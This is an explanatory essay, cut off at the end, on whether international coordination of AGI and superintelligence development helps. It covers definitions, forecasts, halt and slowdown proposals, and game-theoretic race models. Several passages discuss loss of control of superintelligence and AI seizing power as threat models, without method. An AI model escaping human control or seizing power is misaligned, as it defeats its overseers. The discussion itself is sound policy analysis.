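# Does International Coordination of AGI and Superintelligence Development Help or Hinder Good Outcomes?

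## What would it mean to coordinate AGI development?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work people do. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it, and governments have so far mostly left the pace to them. International coordination means agreement between governments, binding or voluntary, on whether anyone builds AGI, and if so who, how fast and on what terms. Supporters hope it would prevent a catastrophe, while critics fear it would delay large benefits or give too much power to whoever runs it. People on both sides use the word "coordination" for arrangements that have little in common, and they often disagree about what a good outcome is.

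### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. One of the most exact, from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) requires only performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system could pass this looser test years before the strict one, for instance because it cost too much to run.

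Any agreement that takes effect when AGI arrives needs somebody to declare that it has arrived. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether its new model, GPT-6 Astra, met the definition, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", a remark Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. AGI was once a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and Siegler observes that even these two business partners never agreed on what the term meant. Rival governments will therefore probably need a trigger that is easier to measure.

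AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AGI might resemble a very large, cheap, skilled workforce, but superintelligence would have no human equivalent. Most fears about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI, concern superintelligence.

AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI, the improved systems do that research better, and progress speeds up again. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, and that improvements after training gave perhaps another threefold. Together these amount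 to growth of more than 30-fold a year, while the world's total research effort grows by less than 5%. As long as AI contributes a small share of that effort, its growth barely affects the total. Once its contribution rivals the human one, the total starts growing at roughly the same rate as AI's contribution, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress could then happen in a decade.

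*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI would speed up progress unevenly. Mathematics and computer science would advance quickly, while human decision-making and fields that wait on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would lag. To illustrate, the paper describes the twentieth century running at ten times its real speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on a reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Diplomats negotiate at human speed, so an agreement first proposed during an intelligence explosion might well come too late to affect it.

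### How close is it?

Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as it was a year ago, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access for the assessment, but outsiders cannot fully check the finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster, and much of that evidence was ambiguous anyway.

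The assessment moved forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) work from METR's central guess, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Unless someone deliberately slows progress, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

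Others who take the same evidence seriously are more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if none existed at the end of 2028. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI in two to three years.

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect AGI much later. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, said 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The gap between these forecasts and 2027 comes partly from the strict definition, partly from the survey's date (six months before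 the METR assessment) and partly from plain disagreement.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone, superforecasters most of all, had expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. This is a good reason to discount AGI forecasts as late as 2050. But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and forecasting AGI, if its definition covers every desk job, is more like forecasting those effects than forecasting a mathematics benchmark. An agreement might have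 a year to make a difference or might have to last for decades, and its terms would need to be rather different in each case.

### Five options

**Halt.** Governments agree not to build superintelligence until they jointly decide that agreed conditions have been met. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems, which might take decades of research to lift safely. The ban binds every signatory, including whichever is ahead in AI development. Everyone shares the lower risk but has to wait for the benefits of more capable AI.

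**Verified slowdown.** Development continues under a shared limit on capability that rises gradually. The signatories set the limit, inspectors check that nobody exceeds it, and work below it stays legal. Companies and their customers still get the benefits of whatever the limit allows, but later than they otherwise would. Lifland and colleagues want something similar, starting with an industry-wide pause or "pacing" and followed by an international agreement.

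In a **joint project**, several governments own and oversee a single AGI project, and proposals of this type generally forbid frontier development outside it. The member governments make the decisions, but seldom with equal power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) favours a version modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project day to day, other members would have real influence over a few decisions, and non-member countries would still share broadly in the benefits.

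**Unilateral lead.** One country or alliance reaches AGI first, and its government makes the decisions and sets terms afterwards. Nobody else has agreed to any prohibition, but a large enough lead would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to dominate everyone else, and it could then forbid whatever it liked. The benefits go to the leader and those it chooses to include. Barnett and Scher base their American version of this on ideas from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei.

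**Uncoordinated development.** Many companies and countries build AGI with no agreement that limits or directs them. Companies make their own decisions within their countries' laws, and the benefits reach investors and paying users quickly. Barnett and Scher accept that this would bring fast economic gains but doubt that it can last, because they expect governments to want more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces.

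Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, and they describe the rival options as critics. They rate the risk of losing control as low under a halt and high under both an American national project and the present light-touch approach. Perhaps more tellingly, they give the halt they favour only a middling score on the danger of bad lock-in, meaning harmful values or institutions that nobody can later change. That score is no better than the one they give light-touch development. They also describe a situation outside these five, in which countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage rather than by signing an agreement.

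The first three options all count as coordination, but an argument against one may not apply to the others. For example, the objection that coordination postpones cures for disease applies fully to a halt, but a joint project could in principle run as fast as its chips allow. Forethought discusses a different worry, that the first project to build AGI could grow into a de facto world government. This is a serious problem for a joint project and for a unilateral lead, but hardly one for a halt, at least while the halt holds and nobody has such a project.

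Proposals vary widely even within a single option. One of Forethought's proposals would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI research, and would encourage others, such as forecasting. In another, the United States would pause frontier development for one month once AI crosses set thresholds, and would convene other countries to draft treaties. Reasonable doubts about whether inspectors could police the world's chips for thirty years barely apply to a one-month pause. The options can also follow one another. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt is "not a complete strategy", because something has to come after it.

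### What counts as a good outcome

Avoiding disaster is part of a good outcome, but the philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that it may be the smaller part. He treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, *Surviving* and *Flourishing*. Forethought's *Better Futures* defines Surviving as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, such as from extinction, and Flourishing as the expected value of the future if that loss does not happen. Flourishing can in principle be negative, because it includes futures full of suffering.

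MacAskill roughly estimates that the chance of survival is above 80% and that a surviving future would be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, and the best feasible future is worth 1, eliminating the risk to survival would add 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 in expected value. Making the surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would add 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill does not conclude that safety work is a waste of time, since nobody knows how easy it is to improve the long-run future. But a policy that raises the chance of survival can still lower expected value if it makes the surviving future worse.

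To compare policies on AGI, the sum also needs a cost for delay, which MacAskill's calculation leaves out:

expected value = Surviving × Flourishing − cost of delay

For example, suppose that without an agreement humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and give the future that follows a value of 1. Suppose an agreement raises the chance of survival to 90% but cuts the value of the future by a quarter, perhaps because the regime that enforces it keeps power permanently. Ignoring delay, the expected value falls from 0.80 to 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the agreement is worse overall even though it makes survival more likely. These numbers are made up, and modest changes to them would reverse the result.

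| Invented case | No agreement | Agreement | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.80 | 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 | No agreement |
| The agreement cuts the future's value by only 5% | 0.80 | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | Agreement |
| Survival without an agreement is only 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 | Agreement |
| A 5% cut, plus a delay cost of 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.855 − 0.10 = 0.755 | No agreement |

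If the chance of survival is 80% without an agreement and 90% with one, the agreement breaks even when it reduces the value of the future by about 11%. If it reduces that value by 25%, it is worse than no agreement even if it guarantees survival, because its expected value is then only 0.75, compared with 0.80 without it. But an agreement with the same 25% loss and a 90% chance of survival is better than none if the chance of survival without it is below 67.5%. This probably explains much of the disagreement. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, while MacAskill thinks survival is fairly likely, so they could agree on every detail of a treaty, including the harm it would do, and still disagree about whether to sign it.

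An agreement could also raise the value of the future. MacAskill's aim is viatopia, his term for a state in which the risk of extinction is very low, many moral views can thrive, and society makes its major decisions by careful reflection. If an agreement gave society time to reach that state, Flourishing would increase, and the sign in the first row of the table would be wrong.

The two factors are not independent either, so simply multiplying them slightly overstates the value of safety measures. MacAskill points out that a world in need of rescue is more likely to be badly coordinated and badly run, so its future is probably worth less than average. In the second row of the table, suppose the extra ten points of survival lead to futures only half as good as the rest. The agreement's total then drops from 0.855 to about 0.81, barely above the total for doing nothing. But a world that has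 negotiated and kept a treaty on AGI is to that extent better coordinated than before, so some of the discount may no longer apply.

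## Does racing make catastrophe more likely?

An agreement can raise the chance of survival only if development without one is more dangerous than it needs to be. The usual argument that it is more dangerous starts from the fact that safety work slows development. Testing a system, guarding it against theft and learning how to control it all take researchers, chips and time that a developer could spend on making the system more capable. A developer could accept this delay if it had no rivals, but in a race the delay makes it fall behind. If it expects its rivals to skip the same work, its caution may only give the lead to a less careful developer. Every developer can reason this way, even if they would all prefer to go slowly.

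*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a similar case from the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to wait for more calculations. The project team showed that this was improbable, but he and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

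### Rivals, enmity and information

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this reasoning into a model that later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

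Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Here e is the enmity between teams, and μ is how much capability matters relative to corner-cutting. Below the cap, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the safety level. A higher μ makes the race safer because teams gain relatively less from cutting corners.

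Setting μ to 2 makes the widest possible gap in ability count for twice as much as the gap between full precautions and none. The paper's formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

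Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because teams can use it to tell when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that can see a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra rivals make the race safer because a weak and reckless team becomes less likely to win. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can also be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

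In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead model a race between two states in which luck also matters, and they call the race more decisive when a small lead wins more reliably. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety improves a state's chance of winning by more. When the states know each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, but both drop their precautions if they are close. Unless the race is very decisive, the first effect is stronger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In the case the paper plots, private knowledge becomes safer above a decisiveness of 6, the level at which a lead equal to a tenth of what full safety would take off a state's score gives about a 65% chance of winning.

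Their historical examples fit this pattern. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile factories but offered no proof. The US Air Force privately believed that the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof that the two sides were close in space technology, and President Eisenhower promptly gave the American satellite programme higher priority. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to do the same. These cases show how governments react to news about a rival, but building more missiles is different from skipping safety work, so they are weak evidence for the part of the model about safety, which matters most here.

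Hostility also affects when a laggard will use a dangerous technology. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile laggard uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader, but a very hostile one may use it while still behind. Treaty inspectors who revealed each side's research progress might therefore calm a lopsided race but intensify a close one. Inspectors who reported only whether anyone had broken a limit would probably avoid this problem.

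### What a common speed limit could change

None of these models includes the passage of time, so they cannot show what extra time is worth. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger comes both from having a powerful system in use and from each step to a more powerful one. Safety research steadily reduces both, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. If the companies go slowly, people will know more about controlling each level of capability by the time it arrives.

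In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research, set to maximise the companies' joint payoff, stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. If the companies kept racing but each put a quarter of its computing power into safety, five times the normal share, the chance would fall only to 53.6%. One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also does not expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to slow the race. Its safety audits could lower the risk somewhat, but it does not limit speed, so each company gains as much as before from going faster.

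Much of this contrast comes from the inputs. The 75% is a judgment the AI Futures Project made in a worked example, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The result also depends on safety researchers learning something useful from weaker systems. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous ones. Anyone who thinks the important safety problems will appear only with superintelligence should therefore expect less from a slowdown than Gan does.

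Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately published every capability finding, because none could then get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, because knowing that a rival is close encourages a company to speed up only if it can gain a lead by doing so. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

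### When would a state choose to pause?

Even if a common limit would make everyone safer, governments might still refuse it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when stopping would be in a state's own interest. In their model two states each choose, once, whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Five quantities decide the outcome:

- The **capability gap**, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
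- The **winner's advantage**, W, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.
- The **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, C, falls on both states, whoever built it. It can be greater than 1, which means that the harm exceeds the value of winning.
- **Technological uncertainty**, σ, makes the result depend less on who is ahead.
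- The **safety level**, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. A racing winner therefore loses control 15% of the time.

A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s′ is the rival's safety level. The first bracket covers a win, with its risk of catastrophe if the state raced. The second covers a loss, in which the state depends on the rival's precautions.

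If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses improves the odds, by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ. Comparing the payoffs gives two thresholds for C. A state pauses if its rival does when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

and it pauses even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

where P is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

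If two equal rivals have W = 1 and σ = 0.2, then P is 0.5 and B is 0.75. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races instead, its chance of winning rises to 68%, and its expected payoff is 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C). That is 0.58 if C is 0, so the state gains by cheating, but the payoff falls to 0.50 when C reaches about 0.76. Above that level, neither state gains by racing if the other pauses.

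Now suppose the rival is racing. A state that pauses still has a 32% chance of a safe win but also faces the rival's 15% risk whenever the rival wins, so its payoff is about 0.32 − 0.10C. If it races too, its payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing is better only when C exceeds about 2.16.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four worlds. When C is below 0.76, these equal rivals are in *Preemption*, where both race regardless of what they would prefer to agree on. Between 0.76 and 2.16 they are in *Trust*, where it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. Above 2.16 they are in *Safe Harmony*, where each pauses whatever the other does.

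The fourth world, *Subversion*, arises only when one rival is ahead of the other. If Δ is 0.2, the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice. If C is also 1, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it has a good chance of winning safely. The laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 27% to 44%. Equal rivals could sustain a mutual pause at the same C.

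The thresholds move a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Equal rivals | Pauses if the other does, above C of | Pauses regardless, above C of |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.2, 15% risk | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.2, 15% risk | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2, 5% risk | 1.21 | 1.70 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2, 30% risk | 0.29 | 3.06 |

If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, and both thresholds drop sharply. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore help stop a race. Halving σ to 0.1 makes corner-cutting more likely to decide the result, and then hardly any plausible value of C would give a state reason to pause alone.

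In this model, a riskier race makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, but it makes pausing alone harder to justify. Skipping more safety work speeds up development, so a rival that keeps racing pulls further ahead.

### How much trust a pause needs

In the Trust world, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.2 and C = 1, pausing is better than racing by only about 0.02 if the rival pauses, and worse by about 0.06 if the rival races. A state should therefore pause only if it is at least 70% sure that its rival will. The required confidence falls to 30% at C = 1.5 and about 6% at C = 2, so fear of losing control can partly substitute for inspections.

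The two governments also have to share that fear. Roussel and colleagues give both governments the same C, but suppose one privately puts it at 0.5 and the other at 1.5. The first races regardless, and the second, knowing this, races too. The less worried government therefore decides the outcome, and making the other more worried would change nothing unless its C rose above 2.16.

One experiment gives some support to the idea that competitors respond to each other more than to the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people race in pairs. In each round, Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose Unsafe about as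 often at 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The most reliable predictor was whether the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Falling behind also seemed to encourage risk-taking, but this result was weaker and was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses and ran them after the data failed to support their original hypotheses. The risk was also private, so a reckless player endangered nobody else. Governments facing a shared catastrophe might be more careful than these players, or less careful if they expect others to suffer much of the harm.

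### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate if the other does and defect if the other defects. A treaty in a trust dilemma therefore only has to assure each side that the other will comply, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it has to stop each side from defecting even when it expects the other to comply.

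Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, show that the same simple model can produce either game. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of arriving first, where x is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

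(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma if the left side is smaller. For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so that the left side is 2. If both keep to the baseline, each expects 6. If c is 1, a country that accelerates alone expects 7 and is tempted. If c is 3, it expects only 5 and would rather not.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence must be a trust dilemma, in which each state does best if both hold back. Governments would race only if they thought the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but a rival that believed this might go to war to stop the project. A system that could overwhelm every army would be disastrous if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could overpower their own country's institutions. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one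 races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On those figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will, so they say verification could be far from perfect.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker than it looks, because a decisive advantage increases the prize as well as the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, raising W from 0.7 to 1 lifts the threshold for a mutual pause from 0.23 to 0.76. For belief in a decisive advantage to make restraint more attractive, it would have to add at least that much to the feared cost of losing control. It may well do so, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

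They also describe a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it built it, and that if it held back, there would be a 20% chance of China building it instead. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as disastrous as losing control, it will build superintelligence. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

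The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out how much risk is enough. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and a side that builds it alone is certain to win unless it loses control. The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of losing control exceeds

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + harm of losing control)

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the chance of losing control must exceed 50% for deterrence to work, but if it is nine times as bad, 10% is enough. The essay uses this calculation against the commentator Hunter Ash, who had written that the risk would need to be well over 50%.

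This formula does not include how bad losing the race would be, because neither side loses if both hold back. Fear of losing still matters in a trust dilemma, because the worse losing would be, the more harmful it is to misjudge the other side's intentions.

The models also differ on whether one country's caution helps. In Abraham and colleagues' model, one country accelerating is enough to incur the full cost, so the other gains nothing by holding back, however high c is. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and a cautious state might still win, so its caution can help. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both sides take fewer precautions, because each side's safety depends partly on the other's precautions.

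### Can cooperation last if someone can win outright?

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes cooperate if they expect to keep meeting, because cheating today would bring retaliation tomorrow. With AGI, however, there may be no later rounds, and a country that has lost the race may be unable to retaliate. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building superintelligence and "firing" it could be the same act. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the essay also quotes, thinks that any arms-control agreement would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race for the same reason.

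Abraham and colleagues build this into their model by letting AGI arrive at random in any round. If p is the chance that it does not arrive in the current round, and each country sticks to one strategy throughout, cooperation holds when

[(1 − p)/p] × (one-off temptation to accelerate) < gain per round from staying at the baseline

In the earlier example with c = 1, the temptation is 1. If p is 95%, a gain of about 0.05 per round is enough to sustain cooperation. If p is 50%, the gain has to be 1, or 19 times as much. Promises of future rewards and threats of future punishment therefore become less effective as AGI approaches, unless fear of the technology also rises. If accelerating also brings higher profits in the meantime, the gain is negative, and only the threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement.

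This is a strong objection if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a trust dilemma, restraint is worthwhile even in a single round, without the threat of future punishment. Detection still matters, because a state that holds back needs to discover cheating while it can still respond. A country that cheats in secret probably also thinks the danger is small, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those who drop safety altogether may win the race. An agreement that stopped only the careful developers could therefore leave the most reckless one in the lead. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) suggests that existential risks that build up on the way to AGI could create the conditions for cooperation.

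### How far to trust the models

The models start from the assumption that racing is dangerous, so they do not prove it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call this a central assumption of their argument. The assumption is plausible, since people in a hurry skip checks, but it need not always hold. Abraham and colleagues note that an accelerated programme might have small accidents, provoke a public backlash and end up slower. Some safety work also makes systems more useful, so a developer in a race would do it anyway.

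Roussel and colleagues take their 15% risk from surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Respondents were estimating the risk from advanced AI in general, but the model depends on the difference between the risk in a race and the risk after a pause. Roussel and colleagues set the second risk to zero, which assumes that a pause solves the control problem completely. If a pause only halved the risk, it would be worth much less.

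Their mutual pause also assumes that waiting loses nothing. One state still builds superintelligence and wins, with the same odds as before. This is closer to a perfectly safe race than to the decades-long moratorium that Barnett and Scher describe. If each state lost just 5% of the value of a safe win by waiting, the threshold for a mutual pause would rise from 0.76 to about 1.25 in the case with W = 1 and σ = 0.2. The size of that loss is a separate dispute, but leaving it out favours a pause.

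The model has only two players and one move, so it also leaves out companies, elections and any chance to change course. Roussel and colleagues expect that a moratorium would be rational in fewer cases if the model included more states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, most of them presumably nowhere near the frontier. If states could move repeatedly, they could start with a short pause and build trust, but each would also have to watch for the moment when its rival valued a head start more than a little more safety.

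Even with perfect inputs, these models would show only when restraint serves the states or companies in the race. C measures the harm that a government expects to its own country, and a government might ignore most of the harm to other countries and future generations. It might also agree to a pause that benefited it but kept a valuable technology from everyone else. Gan's common rule has the same limitation, because it leaves out consumers and anyone else without a stake in the companies. Whether a pause that governments would accept is good for the world depends on what people would lose from the delay and on what the winner would do with its power.

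## Should one country or alliance try to get there first?

If rivals will build superintelligence regardless of any agreement, a country that trusts its own intentions may prefer to build it first. Most people who want the United States or a group of democracies to be first accept that racing is dangerous. They think a close race is the most dangerous kind, and they want their side to end it by getting far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken.

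### The case for a lead

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a detailed version of this argument. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. Over that period, today's methods of controlling AI would stop working, and failures that had been merely embarrassing could become catastrophic. His plan is to gain enough control over slightly superhuman systems to trust them, and then have millions of them work out how to control their successors. This might require delaying the next training run or giving most of the available computing power to safety, which would be very hard for a country with a rival right behind it. A country with a "healthy lead" could give up part of that lead, and even a few months might allow a lot of safety research because automated researchers would work so fast.

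The leading country or alliance would then negotiate from strength. Aschenbrenner thinks only American leadership could realistically produce an international regime to stop dangerous forms of superintelligence from spreading.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related proposal in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Katzke and Futerman quote his call for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", which he hoped would lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which focuses on the dangers, including AI seizing power for itself. He still wanted democracies to outpace autocracies, though carefully, and he backed controls on chip exports to China, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. He also said democracies should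 use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

Four months later his company, Anthropic, argued in *2028* (2026) for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thought democracies might secure by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic expects that if Chinese companies were level or close behind, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also thinks talks with China about safety would go best with the United States well ahead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with the companies it wants to restrict. The US government took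 a similar position in its AI Action Plan (2025), which has "Winning the Race" in its title and, as *Against racing to AGI* notes, calls victory "imperative".

The case for racing rests on three premises: a rival will not stop, the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a democratic winner would be better for the world. A purely self-interested state could do without the last premise, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* argues mainly against that self-interested version. Their later paper with Matthew Rendall, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warns that a country that races may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds.

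### Is a rival certain to race?

China's government wants a strong AI industry. Anthropic points to tens of billions of dollars of investment in AI and chips, and to the armed forces' purchases of commercial models. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is staking its security on superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story that China is racing to superintelligence was created and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors".

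In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly observed that researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and that companies released many frontier models for anyone to download. Some of this evidence may be out of date, since Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models private. A government could also race in secret, at least for a while.

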